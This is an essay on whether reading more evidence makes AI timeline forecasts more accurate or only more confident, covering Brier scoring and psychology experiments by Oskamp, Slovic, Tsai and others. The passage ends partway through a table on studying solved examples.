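# Does reading more evidence improve AI timeline forecasts, or only raise confidence?

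## Confidence, accuracy and the scoring of AI timeline forecasts

A timeline forecast gives the probability that a stated AI milestone will arrive by some date, or spreads probability over a range of dates. A milestone is a capability or effect whose arrival someone can check, such as completing a full day's programming work unaided. Much of the interest is in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches skilled people across most mental work, and in the automation of AI research itself. Survey panels, forecasting websites, research groups and individual analysts publish these forecasts and revise them as evidence comes in.

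Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, reviewed seven bodies of evidence, including company revenues, test results and a mathematical discovery, and ended up expecting AGI about a year sooner. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely moved their dates but felt "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved. An analyst who spends a month reading about AI may well end up with both a different probability and more confidence in it, which leaves open whether the new forecast is better than the old one.

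Feeling more confident in a forecast after reading more evidence does not show that the forecast has improved. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp found that clinicians who read more of a case file became much more confident but hardly more accurate. In later geopolitical forecasting tournaments, however, confidence and accuracy rose together. Comparing such results requires measuring confidence and accuracy separately.

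### The measures

On a yes/no question, confidence is the probability a forecaster gives to the more likely outcome, which can differ from their probability that the milestone will be reached. An analyst who goes from 30% to 10% on "AGI by 2028" has become more confident, because they are now 90% sure it will not happen, up from 70%. One who goes from 20% to 45% has become less confident, even if they feel they learned a lot from the reading.

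Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happened, and two common measures of it are the hit rate and the Brier score. The hit rate is the share of questions on which the outcome judged most likely occurred. It is crude because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept it as a sanity check but not as a main measure, since it gives forecasters no reason to report their honest probabilities. The Brier score, which does give them a reason, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

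A forecaster's Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated but have no resolution. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a question about each. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else looks worse calibrated on this one conclave, but it is more useful and has a better Brier score (about 0.0085 against 0.0099).

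Overconfidence on yes/no questions is the amount by which confidence exceeds hit rate. For dates, a narrower range expresses more confidence, and an overconfident range is too narrow. If someone gives many 90% ranges, nine in ten should contain the right answer, but usually far fewer do. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy reviewed the research and reported that 90% ranges for numerical facts, such as the length of the Nile, contained the right answer less than half the time. They distinguished this excessive precision from overrating one's own performance and overrating oneself relative to other people, which researchers also call overconfidence. The distinction also matters for underconfidence, because people often underrate their own performance on easy tasks but less often give ranges that are too wide.

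A spread of dates also implies a series of yes/no forecasts (by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028 and so on), and an analyst can score each one as its date passes. If forecasters become more confident but leave the spread unchanged, nobody can score that added confidence. Lifland and colleagues' added confidence might mean that they expect later evidence to change their views less. That would be reasonable, but it doesn't affect any of the measures above until it changes the published probabilities.

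### From 60% to 85%

Suppose a forecaster answers many unrelated questions of the same sort, gives 60% to each, and the events happen 60% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. The forecaster then reads for a month, learns nothing that bears on the outcomes, and moves every answer to 85%. The events still happen 60% of the time, so the expected score is now 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.85², or 0.3025. That is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question.

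The page *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations* sets out the general algebra. For events that happen with frequency q, a forecaster who always states p can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the unpredictability that remains given what the forecaster knows. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, here 0.25², or 0.0625. Because the gap is squared, a small drift adds little to the penalty. Going from 60% to 65% would have added only 0.0025. The hit rate stays at 60% because the forecaster backs "yes" both before and after, even though overconfidence rises from zero to 25 percentage points.

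If such events really happen 85% of the time, the first forecast was too low, and moving from 60% to 85% improves the expected score from 0.19 to 0.1275. This may be true of AI, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters had predicted slower progress than occurred over the preceding 18 months. The move to 85% improves the expected score if the events happen more than 72.5% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts.

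The forecaster has not learned to tell more likely events from less likely ones in either version. Suppose instead that the reading lets them sort the questions into two equal groups, with the events happening 85% of the time in one and 35% in the other. The overall frequency is still 60%, but the expected score falls to 0.1775. Average confidence rises from 60% to 75% (85% sure of "yes" in one group, 65% sure of "no" in the other), and the hit rate also rises to 75%. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that, in general, being better informed improves the resolution part of the score, while calibration, which the paper calls reliability, is a separate part.

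| What the month of reading did | Forecasts | Expected Brier score | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added nothing; events happen 60% of the time | 60% → 85% | 0.24 → 0.3025 | 60% → 60% |
| Corrected a timid forecast; events happen 85% of the time | 60% → 85% | 0.19 → 0.1275 | 85% → 85% |
| Separated likelier events from less likely ones | 60% → 85% or 35% | 0.24 → 0.1775 | 60% → 75% |

Greater confidence is justified when events happen about as often as the new probabilities imply, either because the old forecast was too cautious or because the forecaster can now distinguish events that used to look alike. If the stated probabilities move away from the observed frequencies, the added confidence is unjustified, though it can feel the same to the forecaster. One visible sign of real learning is that, if the original 60% was well calibrated, forecasts across many unrelated questions have to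 include some that fall as well as some that rise.

### Why timeline forecasts are hard to score

Scoring forecasts requires known outcomes, and AI timelines offer few. About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the forecasting website Metaculus, and in late 2026 their combined estimate was 15 April 2030. Metaculus has scheduled the question to close on 24 December 2199. In the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), forecasters rated a list of open problems. They considered it highly important to find out how well long-term AI forecasting can work, but ranked this the least feasible problem on the list. Long-term forecasts take a long time to evaluate, and most of the older ones were too vague to grade.

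A few outcomes can be badly misleading. If a forecaster goes from 60% to 85% for no good reason, the event still happens six times in ten, and when it does, the revision improves the score on that question from 0.16 to 0.0225. Even ten independent questions are too few, because a forecaster whose true hit rate is 60% will get eight or more right about one time in six.

Scoring a forecast also requires a clear definition of the outcome. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes the forecast "AGI 2027" without a definition or a probability. Metaculus gives four conditions for its AGI question, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that they are too strict because they require general robotic abilities, which an AI could lack and still do most remote office work. It also argues that they are too loose because they omit long projects and original scientific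 insight, so an AI could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Forecasts that define AGI more carefully are harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast whether most of the survey's own panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance, with 2050 as the median date if it happens. Treated as one person's forecast, this implies a probability of about 40% by 2050, not 50%. A footnote in the same post describes AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

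When a panel decides the outcome of a question, forecasters are predicting other people's opinions, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an error of this kind in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey, after readers pointed it out. Some questions never get an answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) concerned a contest for chatbots that could pass as human, and Metaculus closed it in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". A test equivalent to that medal is one of four criteria in a far more popular Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, and the post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four.

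Even numerical milestones can be unreliable, because the test used to measure them can change. The evaluator METR publishes a widely used series of time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured on both an older and a newer version of its test. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though the sample is small and the plausible range runs from barely above 1 to almost 1.4. An analyst who joined the two series end to end could therefore mistake the change of test for faster AI progress.

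The last difficulty, and probably the most serious for anyone hoping to build a track record, is that AI milestones are correlated. Most will arrive early if progress is fast and late if it is slow. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with political questions whose answers all depend on one election. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and twenty milestones will all arrive on time if progress is fast and all miss their dates if it is slow. A forecaster who gives every milestone a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. One who gives every milestone 90% scores 0.01 if progress is fast and 0.81 if it is slow, an average of 0.41. The second forecaster is worse on average but has a 50% chance of finishing far ahead, apparently on the evidence of twenty separate questions. A shared trend also weakens the outward sign of learning described above, because one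 solid piece of news about the pace of progress can justify raising the probability of every milestone at once.

The evidence also comes mostly from one source. Costa collected 71 quantitative measurements for an audit of AI progress and found that 52 of them, or 73%, came from the METR series. Given that imbalance, the set was equivalent to about 1.85 equally represented sources. The measurements are a selected sample, not a complete count, and METR's openness about its methods helped make the audit possible, but 52 results from one set of tasks can share the same errors. Costa wants forecasters to state this dependence on one source, along with the exact target, the test version, the system set-up and a scoring rule fixed in advance.

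### Four questions for each case

Studies of information and confidence differ widely in what people read and how they came to read it. Four questions help explain why some readers became more accurate while others became only more confident.

1. Was the added information predictive? A detail can be true, vivid and on topic without distinguishing the events that happen from those that do not. Only information that does distinguish them can improve resolution.

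2. Was it new to the forecaster? Five articles about the same METR chart are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and a forecaster who updates on each of them in full will overshoot.

3. Who chose it? An experimenter may hand out facts in a fixed order, while a working analyst can look for whatever is missing, or for whatever agrees with them. News feeds and colleagues do some of the choosing as well. Wiblin observes that the mood about AI has swung sharply since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology, and what people pass on to each other is likely to swing with it.

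4. Did the forecaster get feedback? *Forecasting AI Progress* notes its importance both for individual forecasters and for the choice of forecasting methods. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Someone who gave AGI a median date of 2050 can learn something from nearer milestones, provided they wrote down probabilities for those as well.

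## Psychologists reading a case file in four stages

Psychologists usually become much surer of their conclusions as they read through a patient's file. *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (Oskamp, 1965, reprinted in 1982) tested whether their accuracy rises as much as their confidence. Earlier studies had given some reason to doubt it, finding that experienced psychologists were less confident in their diagnoses than less experienced people, and that professionals were no better than untrained people at judging others, and sometimes worse.

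### The case of Joseph Kidd

Oskamp recruited 32 judges: eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates. They all read about Joseph Kidd, the subject of a published case study, in four instalments. The first gave only a few basic facts about him, and the others covered his childhood, his years at school and college, and his life from army service to the age of 29. After each instalment the judges answered the same 25 questions about his personality and behaviour. Each question had five options, so someone guessing would get 20% right on average. The judges also rated their confidence in their answers on a scale from 20%, for a pure guess, to 100%.

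| After instalment | Accuracy (hit rate) | Confidence | Overconfidence | Answers changed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points | – |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points | 13.2 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points | 11.4 |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points | 8.1 |

Between the first stage and the last, the judges' average confidence rose by almost 20 percentage points. Their average accuracy rose by less than two points, which is under half a question out of 25. Of the 32 judges, 14 improved, six stayed the same and 12 got worse, but all except two became more confident. At least ten judges therefore became more confident while getting fewer answers right.

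If every judge had attached the average confidence to every answer, the expected Brier score (lower is better) for "this answer is right" would have risen from about 0.20 after the first instalment to 0.26 after the last, slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a 50% chance. This is a rough estimate, because the judges' real scores also depended on whether they were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, which can't be worked out from the averages.

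### Early impressions and later reading

The judges changed fewer answers at each stage. Oskamp took this to mean that they had formed a picture of Kidd from the first fragments, and mostly treated the later instalments as confirmation when they should have reconsidered. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) describes one way this can happen, called "predecisional information distortion", in which people evaluate new information in a way that favours the option they already lean towards. A judge who has decided that Kidd is timid can read an ambiguous story about his schooldays as another sign of timidity.

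The falling number of changes is weak evidence for this reading by itself, because a judge who was learning efficiently would also change fewer answers as each instalment added less to what they already knew. The judges also kept revising their first opinions, changing more than half their answers after the second instalment and about a third after the last. Since accuracy stayed almost flat, they must have abandoned right answers about as often as they found them, and often replaced one wrong answer with another.

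Confidence can rise in these conditions because it depends partly on how easily a judgment comes to mind. Gill, Swann and Silvera argue in *On the Genesis of Confidence* (1998) that judgments come easily when people hold a lot of information that fits together, whether or not it is predictive. In one of their experiments, students watched a videotaped interview and predicted how the interviewee would answer questions about his or her sexual history and abilities. Some students heard only about the person's studies, career plans and home town. Others also heard the person respond to 15 statements about behaviour and attitudes, including one about feeling miserable after doing poorly on a test. Students were most confident when they heard these extra answers and knew in advance what they would have to judge. Across the experiments, a richer picture of someone raised confidence even when it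 did not make predictions more accurate.

Not every detail has this effect. In a further experiment, Gill and colleagues found that "pseudorelevant" facts enriched people's impressions, but plainly irrelevant ones did not. Pseudorelevant facts seem to bear on a question without helping to answer it, such as a man's liking for mystery films when judging his intelligence. Swann and Gill had earlier given the example of someone who becomes surer that their partner has had few lovers after learning that the partner gives to charity and goes to church. A life history like Kidd's contains many such facts, and so do the interviews with AI researchers that someone might read over a month.

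New information can also lower confidence, particularly when it visibly conflicts with what people have already read. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), people who had read half the information about a decision were more confident in their recommendation than people who had read all of it (71% against 65%). When some of the first group then read the missing half, their confidence fell to 67%.

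Physicians also revise their diagnoses when new evidence suggests alternatives, though less if they start out certain. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022), Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues gave 194 family physicians brief descriptions of two patients, each suggesting a particular diagnosis. The physicians then read further findings that fitted that diagnosis but could also suggest others. Their certainty in the first diagnosis fell by 0.85 points on average on a ten-point scale, and they changed or added to it 48% of the time. Each extra point of initial certainty lowered the odds of a change by about a fifth. Across the wider set of three experiments, physicians who were more certain at the start also searched less and evaluated new information with more bias. Some of their reluctance may have been sensible, since a physician with better grounds for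 a diagnosis should be less willing to change it. The results still support a milder version of Oskamp's explanation, in which early impressions slow revision without preventing it.

### A hard test on one man

Oskamp's judges averaged about seven right answers out of 25 at the final stage. Someone guessing at random would get seven or more right over a fifth of the time, and Oskamp did not find the judges' final accuracy significantly better than chance. An average over 32 people normally varies much less by chance than one person's score, but these 32 answered the same questions about the same man, and many probably made the same mistakes.

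The questions were hard partly because the wrong options were meant to be tempting. Across 16 experiments using two-option questions, Koriat (2018) found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy on questions most people got right, but with lower accuracy on questions most people got wrong. Koriat concludes that many studies found a positive link because their questions favoured the correct answer, and that people have no general ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A test full of tempting wrong options favours the wrong answer, so it is likely to make confidence look like an especially poor guide to accuracy.

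The confidence scale may have added a smaller distortion. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers have made too much of overconfidence on hard questions, partly by neglecting the effects of a scale's endpoints. Oskamp's judges could not report confidence below 20%, so when their accuracy was close to 20%, most errors in their confidence had to be upward. This limit could account for some of the seven-point gap after the first instalment, but it can't explain why the gap grew to 25 points, because the scale and the questions stayed the same throughout.

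Repetition is a more serious rival explanation for the growth in confidence. Gill and colleagues point out that repeatedly recalling an impression can make it come to mind more easily, which can raise confidence without any new information. Oskamp's judges answered the same questions four times, and no comparison group did so without further reading, so some of the 20-point rise might have happened anyway.

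Oskamp expected readers to object that the task was strange or the case untypical. Oskamp's reply was that, however odd the test, the judges' own ratings showed they had become convinced they understood Kidd better. This is a good answer about confidence, since judges who found the task alien were free to keep their ratings near 20%. It is a weaker defense of the finding that accuracy stayed flat, a result that might be quite different with another patient or fairer questions.

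The experiment therefore shows that people can become more confident by reading material that does not improve their accuracy. It does not show that useful material fails to help, because nobody established that the later instalments contained what the judges needed. The file may have held too few clues to the 25 answers, or the judges may have missed the clues it held. They got no feedback between instalments, so they could not tell which. An analyst whose material holds too few clues should read something else, while one who is missing the clues needs to learn how to use the material they have.

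### Later studies of clinical judgment

No one appears to have published a replication with the same case and questions, although a study of horse-race handicappers found a similar pattern. The two clinical studies closest to Oskamp's both found that accuracy stayed flat, but neither found a statistically reliable rise in confidence or overconfidence.

Mertens (1981), in *Effects of Differing Types of Information upon Clinical Judgments*, gave three groups of ten professional psychologists different amounts of information about a real client, a 21-year-old computer science student. One group learned little more than her age, sex and subject of study. Another also watched 15 minutes of video from a counselling session, and the third had the video plus her results on a full set of psychological tests. The psychologists predicted how she had rated herself on 15 traits and assessed her on 15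 clinical dimensions. Mertens compared the clinical assessments with her therapist's ratings after 12 sessions. All three groups did better than chance, and the extra information made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. Confidence, on the same 20% to 100% scale, tended to rise with the amount of information, but the trend was not significant even on the clinical ratings, where it was clearest (p = 0.077).

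Each psychologist in Mertens's study saw only one set of materials and answered once, so neither repetition nor loyalty to earlier answers can explain the results. The information did change their diagnoses. Four of the ten who had never seen the client diagnosed her as obsessive-compulsive, possibly because of a stereotype about computer scientists, compared with only one of the 20 who had seen her. But with only ten people per group and individual confidence ranging from 21% to 97%, the study could easily have missed a real rise in confidence or a modest gain in accuracy.

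In the other study, *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026), 86 undergraduates diagnosed illnesses from symptoms revealed in three stages, choosing among four options each time. Accuracy did not change reliably from stage to stage. Overconfidence rose from 15 to 19 to 21 points, which resembles Oskamp's pattern on a smaller scale, but the increase was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues chose the later symptoms to narrow down the diagnosis, and three physicians reviewed the cases. The students therefore failed to benefit from information that was meant to help, although many of the symptoms still fitted more than one illness.

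The reference material students had mattered more than the stage they had reached. Some had none, some studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and some kept the sheet throughout. The five-minute group was the most overconfident and, in the first experiment, the least accurate. Students who kept the sheet were overconfident by only 6, 8 and 3 points at the three stages of that experiment. In a second experiment, students could decide whether to see more symptoms. The five-minute group asked for them after the first stage in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. Studying the sheet briefly beforehand seems to have done more harm than having no reference material or keeping the sheet.

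The broadest evidence on clinicians is about a related question, whether more confident judgments tend to be more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies from 1970 to 2011, covering 1,485 clinicians, and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). Confidence therefore accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The true link may be a little stronger, because journals seem to have favoured small studies with weak or negative results.

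Miller and colleagues describe confidence as better calibrated than scholars had assumed. But clinicians can be slightly surer when they are right and still far too sure overall, so a positive correlation does not rule out heavy overconfidence. About half of the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so 0.15 is an average over quite different situations. The link between confidence and accuracy was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, the situation closest to Oskamp's. His experiment was too early to be among the 36 studies.

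Research on medical diagnosis has found similar results. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which compared confidence with accuracy closely enough to assess calibration. Clinicians were often poorly calibrated, underconfident in some studies and overconfident in others. One study found that extra patient information raised clinicians' confidence even when it had no diagnostic value. Only five of the 77 studies recorded confidence before the final diagnosis, so there is little evidence on how confidence develops while a clinician reads. Aiyer and colleagues also report that feedback during training can improve calibration. Oskamp's judges received no feedback, unlike the forecasters in the later geopolitical tournaments.

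## Bettors and investors given more data

Oskamp's judges could not choose which part of the case file to read next. In May 1973 the psychologist Paul Slovic described an experiment in which experts chose their own information, most useful items first, and still became more confident but no more accurate. He was speaking to investment researchers in Napa, California, in a talk called *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. The experiment used horse racing, but Slovic was mainly interested in how people cope with too much information. He expected the results to hold wherever people rely on judgment to combine large amounts of numerical data.

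### Eight handicappers and 88 variables

Slovic's group at the Oregon Research Institute selected eight expert handicappers, who predict races from horses' past records. The group showed each handicapper a list of 88 variables from the charts that bettors use, such as the weight a horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse last ran. Each handicapper chose the five variables they would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, first using their five chosen variables and then using 10, 20 and 40. The data came from real races but did not identify the horses.

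The extra data made no difference to average accuracy. According to *Additional information*, a page on Jason Collins's blog, 17% of the handicappers' first-place picks won when they had five variables. Guessing would have got 10%, because each race had ten horses. Their confidence averaged 19%, so they judged their own ability well. Their accuracy stayed at 17% with ten variables and with all 40, but their average confidence rose to 24% and then to more than 30%.

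The added confidence would have worsened the handicappers' scores in a forecasting contest. If every pick carried their average confidence, the expected Brier score (lower is better) for "this horse will win" rose from about 0.142 with five variables to 0.146 with ten and at least 0.158 with 40. Giving each of the same picks a 10% chance, as if choosing blindly, would have scored 0.146, which is better than the handicappers' expected score with 40 variables.

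Slovic called the flat average "somewhat misleading" because three of the eight handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. Luck could easily produce that mixture. A handicapper who picks the winner 17% of the time gets about seven races right out of 40, and chance will often move that total by two or three. Luck is a less likely explanation for the rise in confidence, because all eight became more confident. If confidence were as likely to fall as to rise, it would rise for all eight only once in 256 tries.

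The handicappers also became less consistent when they had more variables. Slovic compared their first and second judgments of the same race, measuring how often the predicted winner changed, how many of the five places changed, and how far the rankings moved in total. All three increased, according to the extract from the talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020). If a handicapper names two different winners from the same data, at most one of them can be right. The later variables may therefore have held some useful information, but the handicappers may have used it too erratically to benefit. Slovic thought this kind of random error often defeats people's decision rules without their noticing.

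Accounts of the study differ in ways that don't change the main result. The percentages come from Collins, while Slovic presented the curves in a handout. In the best-known retelling, by Richards Heuer of the CIA, each handicapper predicted every race four times, once at each level of information. But Slovic needed at least some repeat judgments at the same level to measure consistency. Heuer's account omits both the repeats and the consistency finding. Collins describes confidence as the share of winners the handicappers expected to pick, while Heuer describes a separate rating for each prediction.

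### From the racetrack to the CIA

Heuer described the study, then an unpublished manuscript, in the CIA's internal journal in 1979. He later revised the article as *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). American intelligence agencies were spending heavily on collecting information, but Heuer doubted that analysts got things wrong mainly because they had too little of it. He concluded from the handicappers, Oskamp's judges and similar experiments that once experienced analysts have the essentials, more information usually makes them more confident but not more accurate. He suggested moving some money from the costlier collection programmes into understanding how analysts think.

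The book collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The CIA's *Thinking and Writing* says these articles helped start its author's interest in the field, and ASPI, an Australian think tank, calls the book something of a classic. Heuer also developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses for a 1984 government course on Soviet deception, according to Intel Today's *CIA Dr Richards J. Heuer* (2017). Analysts who use the method list several explanations, score each by how much of the evidence is inconsistent with it, and compare the scores with their own conclusions.

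That method fits Heuer's view that analysts should work like doctors, who form hypotheses and then order tests to distinguish between them. He contrasted this with treating analysis as a jigsaw puzzle, in which the picture appears once enough pieces are collected. In practice, he argued, analysts tend to form a picture first and then choose the pieces that fit. He cited research in which medical students who said they relied on collecting information thoroughly were significantly less accurate than average. Cause and effect may be partly reversed here, since a student with no good hypothesis has little choice but to collect more information.

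Heuer accepted that information sometimes helps. He thought accuracy depends on having the right values for a few key variables and understanding how they fit together. Most of what analysts read either adds detail on things they have already considered or has little bearing on the judgment. It makes them more confident because so much of it seems to support the conclusion.

He also expected the value of data to depend on the subject. Analysts who assess whether a military division is ready for combat follow well-established rules, so better data should give them better answers. Political analysts have no such agreed rules, and their assumptions matter at least as much as their data. Forecasting when AI will automate AI research is much more like political analysis, because forecasters disagree about which variables matter and what values those variables have.

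Eight handicappers are too few to support a general rule about experts. Together they made 320 first-place picks at each level of information, about 54 of which won, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three percentage points. They also started with the five variables they considered best out of 88. Someone reading about AI seldom knows in advance which five documents are best, and may gain a lot from reading more until they find them. Heuer warned against taking the findings at face value and said that psychologists might find his summaries oversimplified. The study is good evidence that experts can gain confidence from data that doesn't improve their accuracy, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

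### Company data that felt relevant

A much larger experiment on share prices also found no gain in accuracy, but its participants did not become more confident in the usual sense. In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) asked 196 business students to forecast the prices of three shares three months ahead. For one share, the students saw only a price chart and past returns for the share and the market. For another, they also saw accounting figures, such as book value and operating profit. For the remaining share, they saw all of this plus details such as the number of employees and headquarters location, and general remarks such as that share prices can depend on demand in the stock market.

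The students rated how much of the relevant information they had received on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average rating was 4.0 for the stock with the least information, 5.2 for the one with accounting figures and 5.7 for the one with all the information. Neither their price forecasts nor their accuracy changed significantly. Oehler and colleagues call the added information "placebic" because it made the students feel better informed without helping them forecast.

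The researchers always presented the share with the least information first, so the order may explain some of the initial rise in the ratings. Order cannot explain the gap between the ratings of the other two shares, which they presented in random order.

The students also gave upper and lower limits for each price, with no more than a 5% chance of the price going beyond either one. Their limits implied an expected volatility of 7.3%, 7.1% and 7.5% as the information increased, so their ranges did not get narrower. The students were already overconfident, though. In a separate test of ten questions, their 90% ranges missed the right answer about 63% of the time.

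The students also overrated their chances against each other. For each share, the three most accurate forecasters in each of four groups won small cash prizes. If the groups were equal in size, an average student had about a 6% chance of winning a prize for any one share. On average, the students put their chance at 27% for the share with the least information and 24% for the share with the most. The less overconfident students accounted for the fall. Perhaps seeing more figures reminded them how hard the task was, but the experiment did not test this.

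Share prices over three months are very hard to predict, so the company data may have contained nothing useful to the students. Horse races are more predictable, since the handicappers beat chance with their first five variables. The handicappers are therefore more likely than the students to have overlooked or misused something in the rest of their data, the other 35 variables.

### Football statistics in blocks of six

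People can also become more accurate with extra data and still become more overconfident. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more relevant information. In one of them, which the psychologist Art Markman describes on The Health Care Blog, experts on American college football predicted the winner and points margin of a series of games without knowing which teams were playing. They began with six statistics for each team, such as average yards gained per game, and received six more at a time until they had 30. After each set of six, they made a new prediction and rated their confidence.

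| Statistics for each team | Accuracy (hit rate) | Confidence | Overconfidence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 68% | 5 points | 0.236 |
| 30 | 67% | 79% | 12 points | 0.236 |

The scores in the table assume that every prediction was made with the average confidence. On that assumption, the experts' added overconfidence cancelled the benefit of their added accuracy. If they had kept their confidence at 68%, which almost exactly matched their final accuracy, their score would have improved to 0.221. Markman treats the four-point gain in accuracy as no real change, and some of it may be luck.

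Tsai and colleagues explain the gap by suggesting that people can use only so much information at once and do not allow for this when they judge how much the latest batch has helped. A football expert with 30 statistics may therefore be as confident as someone who has combined all 30, despite having combined far fewer.

Research on experts' knowledge of their own methods supports this explanation. Heuer describes a 1972 study in which Slovic and two colleagues had stock market analysts predict the long-term growth of 50 shares and then explain how much weight they had given to each factor. In studies of this kind, a statistical model based on the experts' predictions describes their methods more accurately than the experts do. Experts believe they use many factors when a few account for most of their judgments. One suggested reason is that people remember considering each factor at some time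 but don't notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once. Simple formulas avoid this problem with combining information, and Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such formulas sometimes outperformed clinicians.

Markman offers a different explanation. Statistics about a team rarely all support the same prediction, so a larger set gives people more chances to pick the ones that fit the prediction they already favour. They also start to turn individual numbers into general impressions, such as that a team has a strong passing attack. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If people can't combine 30 statistics, they need a formula or a shorter list. If they are choosing statistics to support a favourite, they need to look for evidence on the other side.

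### Basketball games with the team names

Tsai's football experts did not know which teams they were judging. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) tested what happens when people do know. In four experiments, people predicted the results of professional basketball games from statistics that included each team's win record and the half-time score. Half of them also learned the teams' names.

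Knowing the team names made basketball fans' predictions less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics. Their accuracy fell partly because they tended to back the more familiar team even when the statistics favoured the other one. Yet knowing the names made the fans more confident, and they believed it improved their predictions. In the last experiment, the fans bet real money. Those who knew the names earned less but still believed that the names had helped.

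Some people saw the names and others did not, so answering the same question again cannot explain the difference in confidence, though it may explain part of the rise among the handicappers and the football experts. The loss of accuracy is also more surprising than no change would have been, because a team's name is useful in principle. A fan may know about the team's injuries, coach or recent form, and a perfect forecaster would never do worse for learning the name. The fans did worse because they relied less on the statistics and more on the names, which were a poorer guide.

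Well-known names may have a similar effect on forecasts about AI. A reader who learns which laboratory produced a test result could give the laboratory's reputation more weight than the result, and feel better informed for doing so. Hall and colleagues did not study this, but their experiment suggests a simple check: making a forecast from the numbers before finding out which laboratory produced them.

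Bettors can also do worse by predicting in too much detail. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes research by Kwanho Suk and colleagues, who drew on 1.9 billion sports bets as well as laboratory data. People who bet on the exact final score were worse at predicting whether a team would win, lose or draw than people who bet only on the result. The finding concerns the detail of the prediction more than the amount of data.

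The handicappers could have stopped after five variables without losing accuracy. The football experts were right to look at more statistics, provided they did not let their confidence rise with each block. The basketball fans would have predicted better without learning the names. Confidence rose in all three groups, so none of them could have used it to tell whether more information was helping.

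### Studying examples with the answers attached

More statistics about a game do not show bettors how well they have been using the statistics they already had, but past cases with known outcomes might. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) tested whether studying such cases makes people more or less overconfident. Fischhoff and Slovic predicted that people who studied solved examples of an impossible task would come to believe they could do it, because people who know an outcome easily find reasons why it had to happen. A person with many details and few cases can also nearly always find a rule that fits all the cases by chance.

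In most of the experiments, paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper studied a small set of examples. Only some volunteers saw the right answers. The volunteers then judged new examples and gave the probability that each judgment was correct. The tasks included telling European from American handwriting, telling malignant from benign ulcers by seven signs, and predicting from a chart whether a share would rise or fall. In the racing task, people tried to pick the winner from three horses, using 26 facts about each.

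| Task | Accuracy, without → with answers to study | Confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53.3% → 77.0% | 64.5% → 74.5% | 11.2 → −2.5 |
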